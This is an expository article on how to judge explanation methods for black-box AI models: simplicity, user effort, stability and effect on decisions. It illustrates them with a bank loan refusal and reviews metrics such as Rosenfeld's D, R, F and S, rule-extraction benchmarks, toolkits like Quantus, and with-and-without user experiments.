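# Judging AI Explanation Methods by Simplicity, User Effort, Stability and Change in Use

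## What explanation methods produce and what the four criteria ask

An explanation method is a procedure that tells people why an AI system produced a particular output or how the system behaves in general. People mostly apply such methods to black-box models, whose workings a person cannot follow directly, such as a neural network with thousands of numerical weights. A transparent model, such as a short list of rules, is small and simple enough to serve as its own explanation. Researchers call the field explainable artificial intelligence, or XAI. In *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Schwalbe and Finzel (2021) trace this label to 2004, though attempts to make neural networks understandable are at least a decade older. Schwalbe and Finzel separate global explanations, which cover a model's whole logic, from local explanations, which cover a single decision.

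Anyone choosing among the many AI explanation methods needs criteria for comparing them. Four possible criteria are how simple the explanation is, how much effort it requires from the user, whether it stays the same when it should, and whether people act differently once they have it.

### One refusal, explained four ways

Suppose a bank uses a model to score loan applications from ten features: income, savings, existing debt, years in the current job, the amount requested, the repayment period, the age of the oldest credit account, missed payments over the past two years, credit-card balance as a share of the card limit, and the number of recent credit applications. The model estimates the probability that the applicant will repay, and the bank lends if that probability is at least 0.70. One applicant scores 0.58, so the bank refuses the loan. An explanation of why this applicant was refused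 is called a local explanation, and there are at least four kinds.

Feature attribution gives each feature a number that measures its influence on the output. Its best-known methods include LIME and SHAP. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) reports that feature attribution has become one of the main ways users of predictive models get explanations.

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME. The method makes altered copies of the application, runs the model on each, and fits a weighted sum of features to the outputs. Copies closer to the real application count more in the fit. The user limits the number of features in the sum, so the explanation of the refusal might list only missed payments, card balance and existing debt, each with a weight.

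*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017) introduced SHAP, which divides the difference between this applicant's score and a reference score among the features. The reference is typically the average score over applicants. Each feature's share estimates its Shapley value, a quantity from game theory that measures the average change in the output when that feature's actual value is added to the possible combinations of the other features.

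The shares in a SHAP explanation must add up to the difference between the model's output for this applicant and a reference output. *The Explanation Game* (2019) writes this as f(x) = φ₀ + φ₁ + … + φ₁₀, where f(x) is the model's output, φ₀ is the reference output and each remaining φ is one feature's share. If the reference is the average applicant, who scores 0.75, the ten shares must sum to −0.17. Missed payments might account for −0.12, card balance for −0.08, existing debt for −0.04 and recent credit applications for −0.02, with income at +0.05, years in the job at +0.03, savings at +0.01 and the other three features at zero. But someone has to choose the reference. If the bank had used the average approved applicant, who scores perhaps 0.84, the shares would have to sum to −0.26, and most of them would change even though the model and the application had not. Sarpong and Commey's central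 claim is that every attribution method depends on a choice like this, and that nobody can interpret the numbers without knowing it.

A rule is shorter, for example "the model refuses any applicant who has missed two or more payments in two years and has a card balance above 80% of the limit." A counterfactual explanation states a change to the input that would have changed the output. For example, if the card balance had been 30% of the limit and everything else the same, the score would have been 0.71 and the bank would have lent. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed such explanations to help people understand decisions, contest them, and alter future ones. The last kind of explanation is a similar past case. For example, the officer sees the file of an earlier applicant with two missed payments and a card balance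 at 82% of the limit, who borrowed a similar sum and defaulted.

### The criteria as questions about the refusal

Simplicity is how much there is to take in. The full SHAP explanation has ten numbers, the LIME explanation three, the rule two conditions and the counterfactual one change. Counting works fairly well for explanations of the same kind. It is less reliable across kinds, since it is unclear whether the past case counts as one item or ten. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) raised this difficulty in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, where they asked how to compare a model that uses few features with one that uses few prototypes (typical examples).

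User effort is what a person must supply, ask, read or check to get the explanation and use it. Even a short explanation can take a lot of effort. The counterfactual takes seconds to read, but someone first has to specify which features an applicant can change, or the method may suggest something the applicant can't do, such as having an older credit account. The past case needs no such input, but the officer has to compare two files line by line.

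Stability is how similar explanations stay when they should. The bank can check whether the same three features still head the list when it runs LIME again the next day, when an otherwise identical applicant earns ten euros a month more, or when it explains the original applicant's result after retraining the model on a fresh sample of its records.

Change in use is the difference an explanation makes to what people predict or decide. After reading the explanation, a loan officer might overturn a mistaken refusal, or might stop questioning refusals altogether. The applicant might pay down the card before applying again. Measuring these changes requires a comparison group that never sees the explanation.

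An evaluator can take a measurement for each criterion either on the explanation itself or on the person who receives it:

| Criterion | On the explanation | On the person |
|---|---|---|
| Simplicity | Number of rules, conditions or features | How much of the explanation the officer can restate afterwards |
| User effort | Number of inputs the method requires; length of the text | Seconds spent; questions asked |
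| Stability | Overlap between the features in two runs | Whether the officer decides the same way on either run's explanation |
| Change in use | Decisions of a simulated user, a program that acts on the explanation by a fixed procedure | Decisions of officers with the explanation and without it |

Most of the literature assigns each criterion to a single category. In *A Meta Survey of Quality Evaluation Criteria in Explanation Methods*, Löfström, Hammar and Johansson (2022) sorted the criteria from fifteen earlier surveys by whether each concerns the model, the explanation or the user. They placed stability under the explanation. Under the user, they placed appropriate trust, meaning a user's ability to tell correct predictions from erroneous ones and act accordingly. They also looked for threshold values in the surveys and found none. An evaluator can therefore show that officers catch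 more errors with one method than with another, but has no agreed way to judge whether either is good enough to deploy.

### Three levels of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim sorted evaluations by how close they come to real use, and later researchers have leaned heavily on their scheme.

In functionally-grounded evaluation, the evaluator picks a formal stand-in for quality, such as the number of conditions in a rule, and computes it without running experiments on people. This takes few resources, and Doshi-Velez and Kim think it most appropriate once experiments with people have already validated the stand-in. They also allow it for methods that are not yet mature and for settings where experiments on people would be unethical.

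Human-grounded evaluation gives people simplified tasks. The participants can be members of the public, who cost less than loan officers and are far easier to find. In a forced choice, a participant sees two explanations of the refusal and picks the better one. In forward simulation, the participant gets an application and an explanation and predicts the model's output. In counterfactual simulation, the participant also gets the output and works out what change to the application would turn the refusal into an approval. Forward simulation deliberately ignores whether the model is right, to separate the quality of the explanation from the quality of the prediction. A participant who correctly predicts all the model's outputs, including its mistakes, therefore gets a perfect score.

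Application-grounded evaluation has real users do the real task or a shortened version of it. At the bank, loan officers decide applications and the evaluator counts the errors they catch. Doshi-Velez and Kim add a demanding baseline, which is how well the officers do with explanations another person wrote.

They say the level of evaluation should match the claim. A vendor can prove by counting that its method produces shorter rules at the same accuracy, but it has to test the method with loan officers to show that the bank will make better lending decisions.

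### Where the criteria came from

Measuring simplicity by counting goes back to early work on extracting rules from neural networks. In *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, Towell and Shavlik (1993) trained networks on two problems in molecular biology, one of which was to recognise promoters, the short stretches of DNA that switch a gene on. They then turned the trained networks back into rules. They called understandability "an ill-defined concept" and measured it by the number of rules in a set and the number of conditions per rule. On the promoter problem, an existing extraction technique gave 322 rules with 1,582 conditions in total. Their own method gave far fewer of both because it allowed rules of the form "if at least M of these N conditions hold". They judged whether a rule set was small enough to read by comparing it with the rules they had started from,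 which came from the biological literature. They also read individual rules to see whether they made sense, and conceded that their method's rules were "somewhat murky", though much clearer than the 3,000-link network they came from.

A few years later, Craven and Shavlik's *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* presented TREPAN, an algorithm that approximates a network with a decision tree, a branching series of tests that ends in a classification. They acknowledged that comprehensibility was "problematic to measure" and used tree size as a proxy. They measured size in two ways, which did not always agree. On a heart-disease data set, TREPAN's trees were simpler by number of branching points, averaging 11.8 against 17.5 for C4.5, a standard tree-learning program. But they were more complex by number of symbols in the tests, at 20.8 against 17.5. Craven and Shavlik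 concluded that their trees were as comprehensible as the conventional ones. That may be true, but they based the conclusion on these counts, not on anyone's attempt to read the trees.

Stability entered the same literature as "consistency". Andrews, Diederich and Tickle (1995), in *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules*, set out four criteria for extracted rules: fidelity, accuracy, consistency and comprehensibility. Zhou (2004), in *Rule Extraction*, described this as the prevailing framework and gave working definitions. Rules are consistent if the sets extracted after different training sessions classify the test examples in the same way. This definition compares the rules' classifications and ignores their content. Suppose the bank trains its model twice and extracts a rule about missed payments the first time and a rule about savings the second. If both rules turn down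 the same people, they are consistent in Zhou's sense, though a refused applicant who saw both would probably not consider them consistent.

Criteria that concern the user came largely from another field, research on recommender systems, which suggest films or products. Tintarev and Masthoff, in *Evaluating the effectiveness of explanations for recommender systems*, listed seven aims that an explanation of a recommendation can serve. Two apply directly to the loan case. Effectiveness means helping users make good decisions, and efficiency means helping them decide faster. To measure effectiveness, they used a method Bilgic and Mooney introduced in 2005. A person rates a film based only on the explanation, watches it, and rates it again. The smaller the gap between the ratings, the better the explanation. Tailoring explanations to each person's tastes made them less effective by this measure,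 contrary to what Tintarev and Masthoff expected, although it may have left people more satisfied. Choosing explanations by a satisfaction survey could therefore easily have led to the less effective ones.

The user effort criterion developed from an earlier one, efficiency, which researchers have measured in seconds, interactions, or steps of dialogue before the user decides. Zhong and Negre (2024), in *Fuzzy synthetic method for evaluating explanations in recommender systems*, collected 147 responses and timed people as they rated films from six types of one-line explanation. The average rating time ranged from 4.78 seconds, when the explanation gave only the film's average score from other users, to 8.25 seconds, when it referred to the viewer's own mood, health, location and weather. The gap between the first and second ratings was largest for the fastest explanation, at 0.30 points on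 a five-point scale, against 0.01 for the slowest. The differences in the gap were not statistically significant, so they do not establish that faster explanations led to worse judgments. The explanation that participants rated most efficient had taken them longer than several of the others, which is a reason to time users as well as give them a questionnaire.

Film ratings are only partly comparable to lending. A viewer learns within two hours whether the explanation was a good guide, but a bank waits years to learn whether a borrower repays and never learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid. Partly for this reason, lending experiments on change in use are easier to run on old applications with known outcomes than on new ones.

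### What evaluators disagree about

Suppose the bank has to choose between the three-feature LIME explanation and the two-condition rule. Some researchers would compare the explanations themselves, using counts and similarity scores that anyone can recompute. The computer scientist Avi Rosenfeld has proposed four metrics of this kind. Other researchers would give each explanation to a group of loan officers, give another group none, and compare the decisions. They value brevity and stability only if these help somebody decide.

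Some researchers argue for doing neither until someone has checked faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model computes. A rule can be short, stable and persuasive and still misdescribe the bank's model. These researchers would choose the remaining criteria according to the explanation's purpose, and Zhou had already argued something similar. When a network misclassifies an example, an extracted rule either copies the mistake and loses accuracy or corrects it and loses fidelity. Zhou recommended dropping fidelity as a criterion when the goal is a readable classifier, and dropping accuracy when the goal is to understand how the network works. The bank's users also have different purposes. An auditor looking for discrimination may be willing to spend hours on a long explanation, while the refused applicant mostly wants to know what to change before applying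 again.

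## The case for scoring the explanation itself

A bank that tests its LIME explanation and its two-condition rule on loan officers will learn which one they like, and perhaps which one helps them. *Better Metrics for Evaluating Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Rosenfeld, 2021) argues that such results may mean little unless the evaluator also measures the explanation itself. The six-page paper appeared in a conference's "Blue Sky Ideas" track and reports no experiment.

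### What a user study can miss

Rosenfeld imagines a company whose model finds 99.5% of cancers in medical scans, where radiologists find 97%. The radiologists catch the few that the model misses, so together they could find every cancer. But the radiologists often trust the model when they shouldn't, and the company wants an explanation to help them judge when to trust it.

One way to choose an explanation method is to test several on radiologists. Rosenfeld objects that such studies are hard to run, and that researchers can construct them in ways that confirm what they already believe about a method. A more serious problem is that radiologists may be satisfied with an explanation that does not describe the model. Many explanations come from a separate procedure applied after the model has produced its output, and the logic of that procedure need not match the model's. Saliency maps, which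 highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered, often look the same whatever the input, but a radiologist may still find such a map convincing and rate it highly in a questionnaire.

This is a good argument against satisfaction questionnaires but a weaker one against studies that count errors. If radiologists who see the explanation catch more of the model's mistakes than radiologists who don't, and the comparison is fair, it hardly matters how much they liked the explanation or what result the researchers hoped for. Rosenfeld also cites an experiment with 3,800 participants in which more detailed explanations made people perform worse. But that experiment was itself a user study, and an advocate of explanations would not have wanted its result.

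The argument is more convincing when the explanation serves a legal or ethical purpose. An auditor checking whether the bank's model discriminates can't rely on an explanation whose logic differs from the model's, however much the loan officers like it. Rosenfeld would score explanations for such purposes pass or fail, and would use graded scores for those meant to build trust or to help people and models perform better together. Rosenfeld would let evaluators use the proposed metrics alone or alongside user studies.

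### Four metrics: D, R, F and S

D is the difference in performance between the black-box model and the best transparent model known for the same task. Measuring it requires no human participants. If the bank's model is correct for 97% of past borrowers and the best short rule list is correct for 96%, D is 0.01.

Rosenfeld's abstract defines D a little differently, as the gap between the model's performance and that of the logic in the explanation. This definition doesn't apply to a three-feature LIME explanation of one refusal, because such an explanation has no accuracy over a whole loan book. The other definition does apply, but it gives every explanation of the same black-box model the same D. The bank can therefore use it to decide whether it needs a black-box model at all, but not to choose between explanations of that model.

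Rosenfeld mostly uses D, the difference in accuracy between a black-box model and a transparent one, to decide whether the black-box model is justified. If a company's black-box cancer model is 99.5% accurate and a transparent model is 95.5% accurate, the company can justify the black-box model only if it values transparency at less than 4 percentage points of accuracy. If the transparent model is 99% accurate, that threshold falls to half a percentage point. Rosenfeld suggests user studies to determine how much accuracy it is reasonable to give up for transparency in a given use.

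R is the number of rules in the explanation. Rosenfeld prefers fewer, on the assumption that fairly simple rules can describe the world; whether short rule lists actually help their readers is a matter for experiment. The evaluator subtracts a penalty from the model's performance:

penalty = λ · max(size − c, 0)

Here size is the number of rules, c is the number of rules allowed without penalty (1 by default), and λ is the penalty for each rule beyond c. In Rosenfeld's example, an explanation has five rules, c is 1 and λ is 0.005, so the penalty is 4 × 0.005 = 0.02. An evaluator who thinks anyone can follow five rules can set c to 5, which reduces the penalty to zero.

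F is the number of features that the explanation takes in, and its penalty has the same form. F does not measure the user's effort, so the bank's full SHAP explanation has an F of ten whether an officer spends five seconds or an hour on it. Rosenfeld suggests that c might be about seven for both rules and features, following a 1956 paper by the psychologist George Miller on how much information people can process at once, but adds that this needs further study.

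A feature built from others can count as a single feature. The bank's "card balance as a share of the card limit" combines two amounts, but Rosenfeld would count it as one feature if the intended users understand it as well as they understand the raw figures. This condition is sensible, but checking it requires asking the users.

S is the stability of the explanation. The evaluator bootstraps the data, drawing new samples from it at random with repeats allowed, and generates an explanation from each sample. The changes to the data should be small enough not to change the class labels. The evaluator then compares the explanations with a similarity measure such as the Jaccard index, which is the number of items two sets share divided by the number of distinct items across both. Suppose one sample gives missed payments, card balance and existing debt as the top three features, and another gives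 missed payments, card balance and income. The lists share two of four distinct features, so their similarity is 0.5. The penalty is λ(1 − similarity), which is zero for identical explanations.

Rosenfeld mentions a companion check, in which the evaluator scrambles all the labels in the training data. An explanation that depends on the data ought to change completely, and one that stays the same is worthless. (The paper has this the wrong way round, and treats a lack of similarity as the bad sign.)

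### Adding up the penalties

Rosenfeld says that evaluators could combine these metrics into a composite score but gives no formula. The simplest score subtracts the penalties for rules, features and instability from accuracy. D needs no separate term. If two transparent models are candidates to replace the same black-box model, the more accurate one has the smaller D, so subtracting D would count accuracy twice.

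Suppose the bank is choosing between two rule lists, A and B. It sets c to 1 for rules and 7 for features. It sets λ to 0.005 for rules and features, and to 0.05 for instability.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| Rules | 5 | 12 |
| Features | 7 | 9 |
| Similarity | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Rule penalty | 0.020 | 0.055 |
| Feature penalty | 0 | 0.010 |
| Instability penalty | 0.010 | 0.005 |
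| Score | 0.920 | 0.890 |

A scores clearly higher, although B is more accurate and more stable. If the bank cuts the λ for rules to 0.0005 and changes nothing else, the rule penalties shrink to 0.002 for A and 0.0055 for B, and B leads by 0.9395 to 0.938.

λ is an exchange rate between rules and mistakes. At 0.005, the bank would accept five more wrong decisions in a thousand to spare its officers one rule. At 0.0005, it would accept one more in two thousand. A and B tie when λ is about 0.0007, which is one wrong decision in 1,400. So anybody who claims that A is the better explanation has to show that an extra rule does more harm than an extra mistake in every 1,400 decisions.

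Counting rules can't show how large the penalty for an extra rule should be. That depends on how the rule affects people reading the list, who might skip it, misread it or take longer, and on the consequences of a wrong loan decision. The evaluator also has to justify using a linear formula, which penalizes the twelfth rule as much as the second. The penalty must also suit the reader, since an auditor can tolerate more rules than an applicant who was refused a loan.

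Rosenfeld gives a λ of 0.005 only as an illustration and leaves the actual value to theory or to user studies, which brings back the studies that the metrics were meant to make less necessary. Leaving λ open also undermines the claim that the four metrics "cannot suffer from any confirmation bias". The counts can't, but a vendor who sells B can look at them before choosing a λ of 0.0005. Fixing λ in advance would prevent that. A study that measured how much an extra rule burdens one kind of reader on one kind of task would be better still. If the figure carried over from one rule list to the next, later evaluators could reuse it instead of testing every new explanation on people.

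### Equal accuracy and agreement

Two models can perform equally well and still make different decisions, so Rosenfeld is wrong to treat them as equivalent when the performance gap is zero, which is the stated reason for using the more transparent one. Suppose two models each judge the same 100 loan applications, yes or no, and each gets 95 right. If they make the same five mistakes, they agree on every application. If their mistakes don't overlap, they disagree on ten, because one model is right and the other is wrong on each of them. The performance gap is zero in both cases. The possible disagreement grows as accuracy falls, and two models that are each right 75% of the time can disagree on half of all cases.

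A nonzero gap D does show that the models differ somewhere. When D is zero, the bank may still be right to switch to the transparent model, since it would lose no accuracy and could read its own rules. This is close to Cynthia Rudin's argument for transparent models. But the bank can't keep the black-box model and offer the transparent one as its explanation, because as many as ten applicants in a hundred would then receive reasons for a decision the bank had not made. An auditor who cleared the transparent model of discrimination would have learned nothing about how the black-box model treats those ten.

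Rosenfeld describes D as similar to an earlier measure called disagreement, but disagreement avoids this problem. In *Interpretable & Explorable Approximations of Black Box Models*, Lakkaraju and Caruana (2017) explain a whole classifier with a set of if-then rules. For each rule, they count the cases that meet its conditions but that the black-box model labels differently. Disagreement is the sum of these counts, so it doesn't use the correct answers. If the transparent model in the example is a set of rules that covers all 100 applications without overlaps, its disagreement is ten when the mistakes differ and zero when they coincide.

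Rosenfeld used performance because it makes different types of explanation easier to compare. This is true because it takes only two accuracy figures, but those figures don't measure whether the explanation itself is correct. Lakkaraju and Caruana also faced the problem of choosing weights. Their method searches for the rule set that does best on a weighted sum of five terms, including disagreement, overlap between rules and the number of conditions. The user can set the five weights or have cross-validation choose them by testing settings on held-back data, and must also set three limits on size. On records of about 33,000 people, some with a diagnosis of depression, their rules agreed with a neural network on about 85% of cases, with an average of ten conditions per rule. Competing methods needed an average of at least twenty to reach the same agreement.

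Munoz, da Costa and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Explainability in Machine Learning Predictions Through Explainer-Agnostic Metrics*, measured both quantities on the same models. They trained four models to predict from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000, and approximated each with a decision tree three levels deep. The neural network's tree had the smallest relative loss of accuracy, at 0.032, but its predictions differed from the network's for 13.5% of people. The tree for XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees, had the largest loss, at 0.065, but its predictions differed from its model's for 12.4% of people. An evaluator who ranked these two trees by accuracy loss would have chosen the neural network's, even though it copied its model less closely.

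Munoz and colleagues also computed a version of S by comparing the features each tree used with those used by trees grown on bootstrap samples. The average Jaccard similarity ranged from 0.19 for the neural network to 0.32 for logistic regression, a simple weighted-sum model. With similarities this far below the 0.8 and 0.9 in the bank's example, the instability penalty would be 0.03 to 0.04, larger than A's other penalties combined.

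Even perfect agreement with a model's outputs doesn't show that an explanation uses the same features as the model. *How do I fool you?* (2019) shows that a rule set can match a black-box model's outputs while using entirely different features, because features often correlate. If people with missed payments nearly always have high card balances, a rule about one can reproduce decisions that the model based on the other.

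### From four metrics to forty-one

Rosenfeld's proposal is one of several hundred. In *Unifying VXAI*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) searched for every metric that evaluates an explanation without human participants. They screened 866 papers in full, kept the 362 that introduced a metric or a variant of one, and merged metrics that worked in similar ways, leaving 41. They sorted the 41 by seven desiderata, or things an explanation should do. They left out four metrics that seemed to them conceptually flawed or unrelated to any of the seven.

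| Desideratum | What it requires | Rosenfeld's nearest metric |
|---|---|---|
| Parsimony | The explanation is concise | R and F |
| Plausibility | It fits what people expect | None |
| Coverage | Every case has an explanation | None |
| Fidelity | It reflects the model's true reasoning | None; D compares accuracy |
| Continuity | Similar cases get similar explanations | S, in part |
| Consistency | Repeating the procedure gives the same result | S, in part |
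| Efficiency | The method is quick to run and widely applicable | None |

Efficiency here means computing time, and nothing in this list measures the user's time. Dembinsky and colleagues considered a related property, how much a user can interact with an explanation, but excluded it partly because it could be measured only by observing users. A bank that relied on these 41 metrics would therefore have scores for simplicity and stability, but none for the effort its officers spend using an explanation.

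Of the 41 metrics, eighteen directly target fidelity and twelve target plausibility, but only two target coverage, two consistency and one efficiency. Dembinsky and colleagues caution that these counts don't show how well each property can be measured, since one good metric may be worth more than several poor ones. Running time is easy to measure with a clock, whereas the existence of eighteen fidelity metrics suggests that nobody has found a satisfactory one. Explanations in ordinary language, the kind a chatbot gives, have the least support, since researchers had applied only two of the metrics to them.

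Size is the third most common metric, with 51 sources. DFKI, the German research centre where the review's authors work, lists ways to measure it in an online version of the review. Researchers count rules, conditions, the depth or leaves of a tree, features above some threshold of influence, examples or words. DFKI credits Rosenfeld with the allowance c. It also lists file size in bytes, which works for any explanation. This would put the bank's rule and its similar past case on the same scale, though bytes may not reflect how hard an explanation is for a loan officer to read.

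Plausibility scores can also mislead. Evaluators usually have people mark the parts of an input that ought to matter, then measure how well the explanation matches those marks. But a model may rely on something no person would have marked, in which case a false but sensible-looking explanation scores higher than an accurate one.

Dembinsky and colleagues acknowledge that thresholds for a good score are still rare. Researchers have proposed combining scores with weighted sums or harmonic means, but they have not agreed on a method and continue to propose new ones. *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI* (2026), for example, combines one measure of stability and one of fidelity into a single "Trust Score". Dembinsky and colleagues also hold that computed scores are useful but cannot replace finding out from people whether an explanation helps.

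They also point out that evaluation can be circular, because many methods already optimise the quantity that an evaluator later measures. Counterfactual methods, for instance, often search for the smallest change that would alter the output, so they can be expected to score well on the size of the change. They cite Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. The bank's LIME explanation is an example. Ribeiro and colleagues defined LIME as a trade-off between unfaithfulness to the model and a complexity term, such as the number of non-zero weights. The bank's explanation has three features because someone at the bank asked for three, so scoring it on F would mostly measure that person's choice.

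### Five rule extractors on eight metrics

Vilone and Longo (2021) ran the largest practical test of this approach on rules in *A Quantitative Evaluation of Global, Rule-Based Explanations of Post-Hoc, Model Agnostic Methods*. They trained neural networks on 15 public data sets and applied five methods that extract if-then rules, including TREPAN, the tree-building algorithm from the 1990s. They scored every rule set on eight metrics. Two measured size, by the number of rules and the average number of conditions per rule. Four measured the share of cases that the rules cover, classify correctly, classify the same way as the network (fidelity), and still classify the same way after a little random noise is added (robustness). The other two were the share of possible outcomes that the rules ever predict and the overlap between rules.

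One data set records whether 30,000 credit-card clients in Taiwan defaulted, which is close to the bank's problem.

| Method | Rules | Conditions per rule | Fidelity | Correct | Outcomes predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REFNE | 8,467 | 1.6 | 0.819 | 0.702 | 2 of 2 |
| C4.5Rule-PANE | 2,885 | 14.6 | 0.942 | 0.748 | 2 of 2 |
| RxNCM | 1 | 1 | 0.925 | 0.778 | 1 of 2 |
| RxREN | 1 | 1 | 0.925 | 0.779 | 1 of 2 |
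| TREPAN | 3 | 12.3 | 0.925 | 0.779 | 2 of 2 |

RxREN produces a single rule with a single condition, which predicts the same outcome for every client, so it could not explain why the bank refused anyone. Because most clients belong to the same class, it still agrees with the network on 92.5% of them, and no method classifies more of them correctly. With Rosenfeld's illustrative settings, RxREN would come first, ahead of TREPAN, which loses 0.01 for its two extra rules. C4.5Rule-PANE would lose 14.42 on a scale where accuracy cannot exceed 1. RxREN's failure to predict more than one outcome would show up in the share of outcomes predicted, which is not one of Rosenfeld's four metrics.

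On a data set of chess positions, REFNE found no rules that met the researchers' minimum fidelity, so it returned an empty list. This list scored zero for coverage, correctness and fidelity. But it also had the fewest rules, the shortest rules, no overlap and a perfect 1.0 for robustness, because it had no rules whose output noise could change.

To find the best method overall, Vilone and Longo ranked the methods on each metric and applied the Friedman test, which checks whether any method ranks consistently higher or lower than the rest. They found no significant difference on 14 of the 15 data sets, including the chess data, for which one of the five methods had produced nothing. On the remaining data set, the credit-card data, REFNE ranked worst (p = 0.033). Chance alone would produce about one result of that size in fifteen tests.

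Vilone and Longo conclude that no method is always superior, but this follows from their study design as much as from the methods. The Friedman test gives the eight metrics equal weight, so when a method gains fidelity by adding rules, its worse score on size offsets the gain. C4.5Rule-PANE had the highest fidelity on all 15 data sets, so an evaluator who cared mainly about fidelity would have had a clear winner. One who cared mainly about short lists might have had one too. Equal weights are also a choice and need justification, just as λ does. Vilone and Longo's recommendation to use the eight scores as a profile of each method's strengths and weaknesses is better supported, and the credit-card table is most useful when read this way.

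### Toolkits

Evaluators no longer have to program these metrics themselves. *Quantus* introduced a free Python package for scoring explanations of neural networks, and its package page now advertises more than 35 metrics. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026) compared such libraries and found that Quantus covered the widest range of metric families, including faithfulness, robustness and complexity. Quantus accepts any explanation in the form of a list of feature weights, so the bank could use it to score its LIME and SHAP explanations, but not its rule or its past case. *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story* (2026) cites a survey that checked toolkits against twelve properties of good explanations, in which Quantus did best with six.

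Other packages fill some of the gaps. *XAI-Units* (2025) offers more controlled tests of feature attribution, modelled on the small "unit tests" that programmers write for software. Munoz and colleagues, some of whom work at the London company Holistic AI, released their metrics in a Python package. They recommend using the metrics to monitor models in service, where a drop in agreement between a model and its decision tree can be a sign that something has changed. Computed scores suit this task well because a bank that retrains its model every month can recompute a dozen scores overnight, but can hardly assemble a panel of loan officers each time.

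Researchers also use the scores to design explanation methods. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) uses Quantus metrics both to evaluate a new way of explaining image classifiers and to choose which layer of the network to take the explanation from. It makes the choice on one set of images and runs the final evaluation on another, which guards against settings that suit only the first set. This doesn't protect against Goodhart's law, because both steps use the same metrics.

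The metrics can disagree even when software makes them easy to compute. *DocXEval* (2026) ranked explanation methods for document-reading models by several metrics and compared the rankings, using a correlation that is 1 when two rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated. Three measures of complexity correlated at only 0.54 to 0.66, and two of the faithfulness metrics showed no correlation with the others. The choice of formula therefore affects any reported "simplicity score". *NObSP* (2026) concludes that no single metric is neutral between families of attribution methods, so it reports several and notes the bias of each where it matters.

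In *Developing Guidelines for Functionally-Grounded Evaluation of Explainable Artificial Intelligence using Tabular Data*, Velmurugan, Ouyang and colleagues (2024) reviewed 65 papers on data in rows and columns, like the bank's. They also warn that fidelity results often change when the evaluator adjusts the test's parameters, so a good score may reflect the test more than the explanation. Dembinsky and colleagues recommend running several complementary metrics under different reasonable settings and, because thresholds are lacking, scoring a random explanation for comparison. The bank could give the ten features random weights and check that LIME scores clearly better.

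## The case for measuring what people do with the explanation

A bank could compute all 41 of the metrics that Dembinsky and colleagues collected without anyone reading an explanation. Some researchers think this rules the metrics out as the main test. An explanation exists to help someone do something, such as catch a mistaken refusal or decide what to change before applying again. On this view, an explanation is worth only as much as it improves how well people do these things, so even a short, stable explanation is worth nothing if it makes no difference.

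In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) argue that nobody can set or measure interpretability directly. (They ran the 3,800-participant experiments that Rosenfeld cites.) A designer can vary the number of features or show the model's formula, and an experimenter can observe whether people predict the model's output, follow its advice and catch its mistakes. Only an experiment can show how those design choices affect what people do. They want interpretability "defined by user behavior, not by what appeals to the modeler's intuition". The experimenter then varies simplicity and measures the change in use.

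### How often researchers test explanations on people

Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, searched a large database for a decade of papers on explainable AI and found 18,254. Of these, 253 had a phrase such as "human experiment" or "user feedback" in the title or abstract. They read those 253, excluded 16 as off topic, and found that 128 included some kind of human study, which is 0.7% of the 18,254.

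The true share is probably well above 0.7%. The search looked for "human" or "user" just before one of seven terms, such as "test", "trial" or "interview". Those terms did not include "study", so the search would have missed a paper whose abstract mentioned only "a user study with 200 participants". Suh and colleagues reply that even a tenfold error would raise the share only to 7%. They also cite an earlier survey of 300 papers from leading conferences, in which one in five evaluated its explanations with users. By either figure, most methods are published without a user test.

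Many of the 128 studies were also weak. Thirteen didn't report how many people took part, and some relied on two or three experts. In many, participants answered little more than a yes-or-no question about whether they found the explanation explainable.

*A Systematic Review and Taxonomy of Explanations* (Nunes and Jannach, 2020), an older review, found a similar pattern. It examined 190 papers that proposed a method or tool for explaining a system's advice. Only 40 of them evaluated the explanations on anything beyond a toy example. Ten of the user studies in the review compared explanations only with no explanations, though some of the others also included a group without them.

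### Building a with-and-without experiment

To find out how its LIME explanation affects decisions, the bank could ask loan officers to decide again on old applications with known outcomes. It would randomly assign the officers to two groups that see the same applications and the same advice from the model, but only one group would also see the explanation. If officers could choose their group, the careful ones might all pick the explanation, and the bank would mistake the effect of their care for an effect of LIME. A third group, given no advice, would show whether the model helps.

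Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues followed this plan closely. In their first experiment, 1,250 people estimated the prices of New York apartments. Four groups had help from a model that used either two or eight features, with its formula either visible or hidden. A fifth group had no model. The two-feature and eight-feature models made the same prediction after rounding for all but one of the test apartments, so differences between the four groups came from how the model was presented.

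Some of the advice has to be wrong, because otherwise an officer who obeys the model without thinking gets a perfect score. With a model that is right 97% of the time, an officer who decides 40 applications will see only about one mistake, which can be too few to study, so experimenters usually add more. But officers who notice many mistakes may become warier than they would be at work. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues dealt with this by putting the hard cases last. Their models added $350,000 for every bathroom, so the researchers invented a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms, which both models badly overpriced.

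A placebo group receives something that looks like an explanation but has no relevant content. *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) used an explanation written for a different case, although language models stood in for human readers. A simpler placebo highlights words at random. Placebos matter because any text can affect people. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) describes an earlier study in which placebo explanations made people agree with a classifier much more often than no explanation did. If the bank's real explanation does no better than a placebo, its content isn't helping. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025) compared a real explanation, a placebo and no explanation on chess puzzles, and the real explanation led to higher scores than the placebo.

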